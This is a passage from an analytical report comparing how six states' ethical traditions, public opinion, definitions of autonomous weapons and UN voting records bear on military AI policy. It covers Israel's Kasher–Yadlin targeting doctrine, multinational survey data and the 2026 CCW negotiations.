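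Military chaplains disagreed as well. Shlomo Goren, the IDF's first chief rabbi, permitted killing enemy civilians only when it happened accidentally in battle. In the 1970s Avraham Avidan, chief chaplain of the IDF's Central Command, published a pamphlet saying that soldiers may, and even must, kill civilians who seem to be good. Other rabbis have attacked purity of arms as an alien, secular ideology, according to My Jewish Learning. They distrust the enemy population as a whole but don't claim that enemy lives are worth less than Jewish ones. According to an article by Resnick, Rabbis Dov Lior, Hershel Schachter and J. David Bleich reject risking Israeli soldiers to spare enemy civilians.

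The same tradition can lead to firm opposition to autonomous weapons. In Sapir's *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare*, Rabbi Shlomo Brody writes that their broad use would be "a terrible moral mistake" from the perspective of Jewish ethics.

### Soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians

In 2003, as the IDF updated its doctrine, Kasher joined an ethics committee with Major General Amos Yadlin, who then commanded the IDF's National Defense College, as Yadlin recounted in JCFA's *Ethical Dilemmas in Fighting Terrorism* (2004). Their paper *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005) is the clearest case among the six states of written ethics that reaches down to targeting. The doctrine ranks the people whose lives a state must protect when it fights terrorists:

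1. the state's own civilians
2. uninvolved foreigners in territory under the state's effective control
3. the state's soldiers in combat
4. uninvolved foreigners in territory outside its effective control
5. foreigners indirectly involved in terrorism, such as a preacher who praises past bombers
6. foreigners directly involved, whom soldiers may harm as far as necessary

The controversy is about the third and fourth places in the ranking. Kasher and Yadlin hold that Israel does not effectively control Gaza even during a large ground operation there, so they rank a soldier's life above that of a militant's uninvolved neighbour. The doctrine also requires soldiers to minimise harm to bystanders and to weigh it against the danger they are averting, but it sets no standard for how much harm a given danger justifies.

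Suppose a gunman is firing from a roof. If soldiers approach the building, two of them and one neighbour are likely to die. If they call in a shell, no soldiers will die but six neighbours will. Under the doctrine, the soldiers may call in the shell unless six deaths are too many for the danger the gunman poses. In territory that Israel controls, they would have to treat the situation as policing and find another way to stop the gunman.

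The philosopher Avishai Margalit and Walzer attacked this ranking in *The New York Review of Books* in May 2009, after Israel's first large war in Gaza. In their thought experiment, which Sloane retells in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah captures Manara, an Israeli kibbutz near the border, and hides among the people there. These people are Israeli citizens in one version, and in the others they are friendly foreign volunteers, foreign protesters hostile to Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in by force. Margalit and Walzer held that in every version Israel may accept no more harm to these people than it would accept to its own citizens. They argued that an army should fight among enemy civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants", so soldiers under fire from the roof of a building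 should try to get close enough to find out who is inside.

Kasher and Yadlin replied in June that the kibbutz cases proved nothing, because Manara is under Israel's effective control and Gaza is not. They accepted Walzer's own rule that attackers must take on burdens to spare civilians, but denied that those burdens had to include danger. They wrote that Israel had taken on other burdens, including warning leaflets, warning shots and more than 150,000 phone calls. They argued that a conscript is a citizen in uniform, and that the state must justify to him each risk it orders him to take. They did not think that saving a terrorist's neighbour was a good enough justification.

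Margalit and Walzer found the point about control misleading. An army attacks a place because it lacks control there, and in their example Hezbollah controlled the kibbutz. They also doubted the value of warning people by phone. American forces in Vietnam had warned villagers to leave "free fire zones", and some stayed because they were old or sick, or had nowhere to go. Someone has to check whether people have left, and checking is usually dangerous. In the August letters, which also included one from Sternhell, Margalit and Walzer narrowed their rule. They said it applies when soldiers themselves impose the risk, and does not oblige a state to give foreigners the health care or police protection it gives its own citizens.

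Sloane, a law professor at Boston University, had three objections to the rule. First, North Korea's rulers would readily sacrifice their own civilians, so the rule would let them kill many foreigners. Second, people commonly think that a state may favour its own citizens to some degree, as a parent may favour a child. Third, no army has ever fought this way. He cites NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which the allies ruled out ground troops because voters at home would not accept casualties, though many analysts thought a ground assault would have been safer for civilians there. The first objection shows that the rule needs a minimum level of protection that applies however little a state values its own civilians. The third counts against the rule as law but less against it as ethics, since armies may all be doing something wrong.

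The Israeli ranking has a different weakness. McMahan argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that soldiers fighting for an unjust aim cannot be entitled to kill extra civilians for their own safety. On this argument the ranking could apply at most to the just side, though in practice every army would invoke it.

By 2016 the disagreement was about whether the neighbour had chosen to stay. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, asked why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of someone who chose not to evacuate. Their objection is strong if the neighbour did choose, but much weaker if she is bedridden or nobody reached her, and a commander often can't tell which is true. Walzer himself has become less certain. He told Haaretz that Hamas's tunnel city beneath Gaza was a new form of war, and that he found it hard to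 decide what risks soldiers should take there.

The doctrine's official standing is unclear. Harel (2009), a military correspondent, reported that Moshe Ya'alon, the chief of staff at the time, did not make the document binding. Kasher told Harel that Ya'alon and his successors had adopted its ideas in principle, and that he himself had presented them to the IDF and the security service dozens of times. Khalidi, in *The Most Moral Army in the World*, treats the doctrine as the military's new ethical code, but notes that the IDF had not put the text on its website. Harel also reported that when reporters asked senior officers about civilian deaths in Gaza, almost all answered that soldiers' lives came first. The doctrine may have shaped their answers, or Kasher may have written down what officers already thought. He came close to saying the latter when he told Harel that no army in the world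 would endanger its soldiers to spare a terrorist's neighbours.

If he is right, the doctrine is poor evidence that Israel's tradition affects targeting. Its argument isn't especially Jewish, either. Kasher and Yadlin base it on what a democracy owes its conscripts, offer their principles to any state in the same position, and argue with Walzer over his amendment to a Catholic doctrine. Rabbis who find purity of arms alien use Jewish law to reach much the same conclusion about soldiers.

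Military AI changes the dispute because the ranking depends on a soldier being in danger. Suppose the unit on the street has an armed robot that could approach the building, and one neighbour is still likely to die. Margalit and Walzer would send the robot. Kasher and Yadlin should too, by their own reasoning, since protecting the other five neighbours no longer requires risking a soldier's life. Under the doctrine, we should therefore expect stricter care for civilians where machines take the risk. The doctrine also gives little support to heavy civilian losses in an air strike on a suspect at home, where few soldiers are exposed, unless the strike averts some other grave danger.

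The doctrine also contains a rule that an engineer could write into targeting software. Officers may presume that someone who took part in terrorism remains involved for about six months afterward. If that presumption is their only ground for killing him, they must first search thoroughly for evidence against it, and they may not strike if doing so would put any bystander at risk. If the IDF followed this rule, it would bar strikes on a man at home with his family if the only case against him were that he used to be a fighter.

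### Whether such varied traditions can predict anything

Each tradition has supplied arguments both for and against restraint. The table gives the prediction that reasonably follows from each side.

| State | Prediction from a strict strand | Prediction from a permissive strand |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commanders accept slower or riskier attacks to spare civilians | Commanders use any lawful system that wins faster |
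| United Kingdom | Ministers distrust weapons that make force feel free of risk | Forces adopt whatever keeps them effective and within the law |
| France | No machine decides to kill, even if it would make fewer mistakes | Officers accept a lesser evil when the threat is grave |
| Russia | Forces reject systems that put civilians under direct attack | A righteous cause excuses the means |
| China | Weapons must recognise and spare people who do not fight | Any weapon will do if the Party commands it |
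| Israel | Soldiers accept danger to verify who is in a building | Forces use machines and firepower to keep soldiers safe |

Someone who chose a column after reading the rules could explain almost any policy. Entries in the same column also resemble one another more than entries in the same row do. An American admirer of Walzer and a reader of *The Methods of the Sima* would agree about most strikes, and both would disagree with Mao and with Lieber's harshest views.

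States may also choose the wording that suits them. Bächle and Bareis (2022) argue in *“Autonomous weapons” as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* that the United States and China define autonomous weapons ambiguously to serve national interests and to present an image of themselves. This fits the older suspicion that leaders invoke their culture as a pretext.

Defenders of the idea that national traditions shape doctrine can answer that armies choose one strand of a tradition to teach. They print it on a card and test recruits on it, and after twenty years it is what their officers know. An Israeli conscript studies purity of arms and may never hear of Avidan's pamphlet. A West Point cadet reads Walzer, and a Chinese officer learns Party discipline. Researchers should therefore compare the strands that armies teach rather than whole traditions.

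This is a good answer to the charge that the claim is untestable, but it narrows the claim to the effect of military education and does not explain why the army chose that strand. If generals chose it because it suited the wars they expected to fight, the expected threat explains both the teaching and the rules. Teaching also has a limited effect. American officers had been reading Walzer for two decades when NATO still chose to fight over Kosovo entirely from the air.

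A few predictions do differ between the states. If the French commitment to dignity is real, France would give up an autonomous weapon even if tests showed that it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, whereas American legalism gives no reason to refuse it. If Party control shapes Chinese doctrine, China would keep authority high in the chain of command but accept one operator for dozens of drones. Israeli forces that believe in the Kasher–Yadlin ranking would accept more civilian deaths when their own soldiers are at risk than when only machines are. The British and Russian traditions yield no predictions as distinctive as these.

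## Whether the public in different countries holds different values about military AI

General Moore attributed American restraint to a "Judeo-Christian society", so his claim was about the public as well as the Air Force. If he was right, ordinary Americans should object to military uses of AI that people elsewhere accept. Opinion surveys can test this, and their results are published, unlike most rules of engagement.

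*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026. It covered 1,000 people each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, and each set ranged from advice to full autonomy. The table gives the average ratings in China, France, Britain and the United States. The last row shows agreement with a moral principle, also from 1 to 7.

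| | United States | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.39 | 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 5.06 | 5.52 |
| Identify targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.03 | 5.41 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.93 | 5.40 |
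| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.42 | 4.98 |
| *Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control* | 6.05 | 6.13 | 6.12 | 5.49 |

Respondents in all nine countries gave their lowest rating to fully autonomous lethal force, and on average they rated lethal uses lower than non-lethal ones. But they seldom rejected a use outright. On the scale from 1 to 7, 53 of the 54 national averages were above the midpoint of 4 (the paper incorrectly gives it as 3.5). The exception was the British rating for fully autonomous lethal force.

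The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Americans agreed strongly that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, but leaned slightly towards a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The wording may partly explain this, because the question described a "defense system". A weapon sent out to hunt people would probably have had less support. People may also endorse a principle but set it aside for a particular weapon.

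### Disagreement within countries and between them

National averages don't show how much nationality matters, because people in the same country also disagree with one another. The intraclass correlation measures the share of all the variance in people's scores that lies between countries. Here each person's score is their average rating across the six uses, and the calculation is

variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries) = 0.079 ÷ (0.079 + 1.57) ≈ 0.048

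The result of 0.048 means that about 5% of the variance lies between countries and 95% among people within the same country. It would be 0 if every country had the same average, and 1 if people within each country all agreed and only the countries differed. A country's average typically differs from the overall average by about 0.28 points on the scale (the square root of 0.079), while a person typically differs from their own country's average by about 1.25 points.

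China had the highest average across the six uses, 5.39, and Britain the lowest, 4.61. If scores in both countries followed bell curves with the published spreads, a randomly chosen Briton would be more supportive than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about one time in three. The published averages and spreads for autonomous killing alone also imply a share of about 5%, even though one might expect national ethics to matter more for that use than for satellite images.

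Americans disagree among themselves about military AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were disputing the company's refusal to let its model run fully autonomous weapons. A poll that month by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, found that 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans would let AI companies forbid such uses.

A small share of variance can still matter for policy, because governments respond to majorities and averages. The British and Chinese averages for autonomous killing differ by 1.09 points, and a gap that large could put the two majorities on opposite sides of a yes-or-no vote.

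When Jungherr and colleagues adjusted for respondents' attitudes, age, gender and education, the variance between countries fell 48%, from 0.079 to 0.041. Nearly half of the variance between countries therefore arises because some have more people who, for example, think well of AI or accept military force. This is limited evidence against the influence of tradition, because if a national tradition made people readier to accept force, adjusting for that readiness would remove part of the tradition's effect from the comparison.

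Neither regime type nor religion predicts the national averages well. Taiwan is a democracy under threat from China, yet its average acceptability rating for autonomous killing was 5.06, slightly above China's and well above that of the United States. A shared Confucian heritage could explain the similarity between Taiwan and China, but so could enthusiasm for technology in both places, or a habit among respondents of avoiding the low end of a rating scale. In Europe, Italians and Spaniards agreed more than Americans did with moral objections to autonomous weapons, but also rated autonomous killing as more acceptable.

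### Which attitudes predict support

Jungherr and colleagues also tested which beliefs go with support for military AI. On average across all six uses, people whose belief that AI benefits society was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings 0.63 points higher than otherwise similar people. The same difference in hawkishness went with ratings 0.23 points higher. For principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions, the difference was −0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

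In a further, unplanned analysis, principled opposition did predict answers about autonomous killing (β = −0.17), but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor. Most people seem to judge a military system largely by what they think of AI in general, and to apply their moral objection only to autonomous killing, the use it most plainly describes.

The researchers had expected people who worry about AI to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive (β = 0.13). One explanation they offer is that someone who thinks AI is dangerous may also think their country needs it when rivals have it. American polling fits this explanation. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% supported it if other nations developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds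 them* (2025) pointed out that American defence officials describe the competition in the same terms. At least some respondents, then, dropped their objection when they imagined a rival with the weapon, as the threat explanation predicts.

Attitudes toward allies and enemies had smaller effects. Support for military AI rose slightly with trust in the United States among Britons and Americans, and with distrust of Russia among Finns, Germans, Italians and Spaniards. In France and Britain, support was not linked to distrust of Russia.

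### Problems with comparing national averages

Averages can be compared across countries only if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers wherever they live. The single scale covering six uses failed the standard statistical test for this. Two separate scales, one for lethal and one for non-lethal uses, only just passed. The 5% figure comes from the single scale, so differences in how people use rating scales could have made it too high or too low.

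In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who were more strongly opposed on principle were more likely to leave all six unanswered, so the researchers estimated the missing ratings from those people's other answers. Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticise their armed forces, even in an anonymous survey.

The survey did not include Russia or Israel. The best available figures for them are older, from a late 2018 poll reported in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). Opposition to using lethal autonomous weapons was 52% in the United States, 54% in Britain, 59% in France and Russia, and 60% in China. Israelis split evenly, with 41% in favour and 41% against. That is the clearest national difference among the six countries, though the Israeli sample was only 500 people, who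 were more affluent and connected than Israelis in general. The difference could reflect what Israelis learn about war, or simply their expectation of having to fight one.

The reasons people gave offer some support for a French tradition. Among French opponents, 85% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, the highest share in any of the 26 countries, compared with 77% in Britain, 70% in the United States and Russia, 67% in China and 50% in Israel. This pattern would fit if French talk of dignity had reached the public. But the 2026 survey found slightly less principled opposition in France than in Britain, and more support for autonomous killing. In Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 30% of French respondents were unsure, more than in any other country.

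Some national figures have also changed too quickly for a lasting tradition to explain. Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* reports that opposition rose by 24 points in China and fell by 10 in Russia between the January 2017 survey and the 2018 one. Ipsos had slightly reworded the question, which may account for part of the change, but neither country's moral teaching changed in two years. The Russian figures also predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Ipsos did not include Russia in its 2024 survey.

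### Experiments on moral judgement

Before researchers had much evidence from outside the United States, they argued over whether opposition to autonomous weapons is a fixed moral belief. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and reported on openDemocracy that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly. Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of her question and replied that people's answers depend on the context they are given. Opposition weakened in scenarios where the weapon was more useful than the alternatives. Wording probably still affects poll results. In a March 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, 75% of Americans wanted meaningful human judgment over lethal force, while in a Gallup poll 48% opposed developing autonomous weapons.

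Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, divided people's reactions into four types:

- **Operational outcome.** The person asks whether the weapon works.
- **Moral outcome.** The person asks whether its results are right, for instance whether it spares civilians.
- **Moral instinct.** The person objects to a machine killing, whatever the results.
- **Technology sceptic.** The person doubts the technology itself.

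*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two surveys of Americans and found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This matters for any tradition that claims to forbid autonomous weapons, because evidence that a weapon kills fewer civilians should win over people who judge by outcomes but not those who object by instinct. Two countries with the same level of public opposition could have different proportions of these groups, so their publics could react quite differently as the weapons improve.

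An experiment in four countries suggests that publics weigh the risk of autonomous weapons hitting the wrong target in similar ways. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues gave respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China different information about that risk, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three.

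People in different countries may also share ideas about AI because they watch the same films. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States about stories such as a machine uprising. They found that the stories common in English-language popular culture had spread across borders, with some variation. The culturally distinct stories came mainly from India and Japan. People in all four countries were unsure about the technology, tended to be against it and mostly wanted regulation.

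The best-known evidence of cultural difference in machine ethics comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Online volunteers from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. An algorithm sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Taiwan. France fell into the Southern cluster with much of Latin America.

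These clusters are weak evidence about attitudes to autonomous weapons. Volunteers had to choose a victim, so they could not express the main moral objection to such weapons, that a machine should not make that choice. A clustering algorithm will also divide countries into groups even if their average answers are close, so the clusters do not show how much of the disagreement is between countries rather than within them.

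### Whether armies can hold values their publics do not

Similar public views across countries weaken the argument that a country's rules express its people's values. If American and Chinese targeting rules differ sharply, such a small difference between the two publics is unlikely to be the main reason, and threat, law or party control are more likely explanations. Governments can also disregard what their people think. Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigned for a ban, noted that most people in Russia, Britain and the United States opposed autonomous weapons while their governments resisted a treaty against them.

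Public opinion has some influence, at least in democracies. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found in 2022 that showing British members of parliament the results of an opinion poll changed the politicians' own views on an international question. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance made military officers more reluctant to recommend force. Neither experiment tested whether the public can impose a rule on a particular weapon. Officers would presumably have less reason to care about public resistance in a state without competitive elections.

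A defender of national traditions can answer that the general public is the wrong group to survey. Doctors learn the duty of confidentiality in training, so surveying patients would be a poor way to find out whether doctors keep secrets. Soldiers likewise learn their own code, and military lawyers spend their careers on rules that few voters could name. An institution could therefore keep a demanding tradition where the public had no particular view, or a permissive one where the public was squeamish. This is a reasonable defence of tradition, but it doesn't help Moore, because the restraint would then come from military training and not from the religion of American society.

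The defence depends on evidence from officers, which is much scarcer than evidence from civilians. Most of the military personnel in Carpenter's 2013 survey opposed autonomous weapons, as did most of the civilians. But the military personnel were a small part of an American sample, and they answered before they could have used the targeting software now in service. Researchers could ask officers and civilians in several of the six states the same questions to see whether officers differ more from their own public or from officers abroad. A strong national military tradition should make officers differ from both.

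## What each state calls an autonomous weapon and how it votes on limits

Unlike pollsters, diplomats have to specify which autonomous weapons they mean. Parties to the CCW have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, and the UN General Assembly took up resolutions on it in 2023, so each of the six governments has a record on it. The definition determines what a ban would cover, so a state that defines the weapon narrowly enough can support a ban without giving up anything it builds.

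### How the six wordings differ

The American definition is the broadest. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop. It excludes what the directive calls semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a target an operator has already picked.

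Russia's 2019 working paper for the Geneva talks defined autonomous weapons as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". The definition excludes ordnance, or munitions, so it does not cover a missile that chooses its own target. Because it rules out "any" involvement, it arguably also excludes a weapon whose search area an officer chose.

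Britain used to have a much stricter definition. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 note on unmanned aircraft, and a 2017 publication that replaced it, reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Told to hold a bridge, such a machine would understand why its commander wanted it held and work out how to do it. A machine that followed programmed rules was "automated", however many targets it chose. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of most other governments. The ministry later dropped it, and in 2024 told Parliament that it did not plan to adopt an official definition. No weapon came close to meeting the old definition in 2011, though one built around a current language model might.

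France separates fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones, and its defence ministry's ethics committee opposed only fully autonomous weapons in a 2021 opinion. The committee defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those on engaging targets, beyond the limits its commanders set, and can act without their first assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon may identify, classify and attack targets by itself, provided that a commander has assessed the situation and set limits such as the area and the time.

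China's position paper of 2018 listed five features of the weapons it was concerned about:

1. They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect.

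In a 2022 paper, China used much the same list to define the "unacceptable" systems it would ban. "Acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous as long as they complied with the law of war and people could suspend them at any time. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako interprets the definition as requiring all five features, so a weapon lacking any one of them would not be banned. He found that China kept this threshold in its contributions to the 2025 talks.

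Israel has offered much less wording to examine. Its delegates prefer to discuss the human judgement that goes into designing, testing and deploying a weapon, and have long opposed a new treaty.

### One munition under six definitions

The Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is designed to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find enemy radars, and it attacks one whose signal matches an entry in its stored library. Israel sold some to China in the 1990s, so at least two of the six states have owned it.

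A newer munition might work on the same principle, with a camera that can also pick out military vehicles. The crew could call off an attack by radio but wouldn't choose or approve the target. The munition wouldn't learn in flight.

| | Is the munition autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | It selects a target after launch, and the crew's power to stop it makes no difference |
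| Russia | No | It is ordnance |
| United Kingdom (former test) | No, only automated | It matches signals and images, and understands nothing of its commander's intent |
| France | Partially | A commander set the area and time, and it cannot change its own rules |
| China | Yes, but acceptable | It is lethal but has none of the other four features |
| Israel | Unclear | Israel has published no comparably detailed definition |

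None of the six states would have to give up the munition. The American definition clearly covers it, but the United States does not support a ban. France and China have each opposed a category of weapon, but each defines that category in a way that excludes this munition.

If the Chinese army removed the munition's radio link, no human could intervene or stop the munition after launch. It still wouldn't meet the Chinese test, because it attacks only radars and vehicles and does not evolve. An engineer could exempt even a weapon with all five features from the ban by fitting a working off switch. Few generals would want the weapon without the switch, since it would attack anything, including their own troops. Mako concludes that the position carries little risk for China. It doesn't constrain Chinese forces, because it bans nothing they would find useful.

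The French ethics committee's definition has a similar weakness. It lets French forces use a munition that picks out a vehicle and kills the people in it, if a commander has set the limits. The committee's objection based on dignity therefore doesn't apply to such a munition, although this seems to be the case it fits best.

A narrow ban can still be worth having. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. A ban on weapons that nobody can switch off might stop some future government from trying one. But several armies were already developing blinding lasers in 1995, so they had to give something up to comply.

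The states have since moved closer to the American wording. In March 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks circulated a draft that counts a weapon as autonomous if it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator doing any of the three. On its face, that definition covers the munition. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining such weapons. Agreement on the definition did not settle what states may do with the weapons. Governments that had avoided limits by defining the weapons narrowly could still avoid them by refusing to negotiate.

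### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are recommendations, and no state can veto them. The table shows how the six states voted in the full Assembly. The 2023 and 2024 votes come from the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and the 2025 votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The 2025 account names only the states that opposed or abstained. It names neither Britain nor France, so the table counts both as voting yes.

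| | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| *All states (yes–no–abstained)* | *152–4–11* | *166–3–15* | *164–6–7* |

A yes vote committed a state to little. The 2025 resolution called on the parties to the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and banned nothing. Stop Killer Robots thought the earlier text was weak too, complaining in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few heavily armed states had forced the sponsors to narrow it. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions while it opposed a binding treaty in Geneva.

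Even so, the American change of vote is useful evidence. Between December 2024 and December 2025 the country's religious and legal traditions and its NATO membership stayed the same, but its government changed when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. The resolution's wording is a less likely cause of the new vote, because the 2024 text, which the United States supported, already noted the UN Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty. In September 2025 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, derided legalism, one of the main American traditions, when he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" (Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

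Israel's vote changed in the same year, and Argentina went from yes to an abstention, both without a change of leader. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is close to Trump. Both governments may have been following Washington, though neither vote proves it.

Support for the resolutions has stayed high since. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the result of a vote in autumn 2026.

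### The Geneva talks and the conference of November 2026

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Its talks are therefore a better test of what governments will accept than the Assembly's votes, since a mandate to negotiate could lead to binding rules.

Britain and France have favoured rules that forbid some systems and regulate others, while the United States and Russia have argued against a new treaty. In May 2023 a Russian diplomat, quoted by Hiebert, said he understood that human control was the priority for many delegations, but that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." In March 2026 the American delegation opposed the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations thought too weak.

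China says it would back a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe". According to the Lieber Institute article, this means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. China can thus delay a treaty by continuing to disagree about its scope, or accept one if the scope is as narrow as its own list.

The parties held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

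Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, followed the drafting hour by hour. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, delegations had bracketed every operative part of the proposal as disputed. On Friday the text called for a "framework protocol", and then, as the treaty's supporters gave ground, for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, it still included a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

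The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and the states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST reports that the United States argued for voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with both countries as an opponent of the talks. Løvold attributes the cuts to Russia and the United States. China, which had little reason to object while others were doing so, is not among the objectors in that account.

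Britain and France may also have been less willing to accept limits than their votes in New York suggest. *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short item in the news digest BriefTea, summarises a Guardian report that Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with France's definition and Britain's refusal to adopt one. Both governments can vote for a resolution expressing concern every December and still want to keep the munitions they are buying.

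In these accounts, neither Russia nor the United States appeals to a national ethical tradition. Russia came closest in a November 2025 debate on a separate resolution about military AI. According to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate objected that the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on the "so-called concept of responsible use". He said that humanitarian law contains no such criteria, that the draft exaggerated the risks, and that AI in weapons could reduce errors. These reasons were legal and practical, and he did not mention the Orthodox Church's teaching on war.

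### Declarations on responsible military AI

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a legally non-binding declaration that states could sign.

The United States, China, Britain and France all supported the statement from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries signed, including the United States, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed. Britain and France were among them, while Hiebert lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that refused.

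The American signatures follow the same pattern as the votes, since the Biden administration signed twice and the Trump administration declined. China withdrew its support between 2023 and 2024 under the same leader, so neither a change of government nor a lasting tradition can explain its decision. But China was not rejecting the whole subject. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the five opponents, but does not list China as opposing or abstaining. China may prefer the UN, where it has more influence over the wording, to a summit that American allies organise.

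### What Trump and Xi said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, a few months after both governments had stayed out of the Spanish declaration. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

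The missing text matters because the two governments use these words differently. China has told the Geneva talks for years that weapons must stay "always under human control". By its definition, a munition that finds its own target can meet that standard if someone can suspend it. American delegates had refused the phrase "human control" eight months earlier. Bessent's word, "involved", could mean that a person approves each target, or that a person launched the weapon. Without a text, neither government has committed to one meaning, and both could keep loitering munitions.

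### Whether tradition predicts the votes

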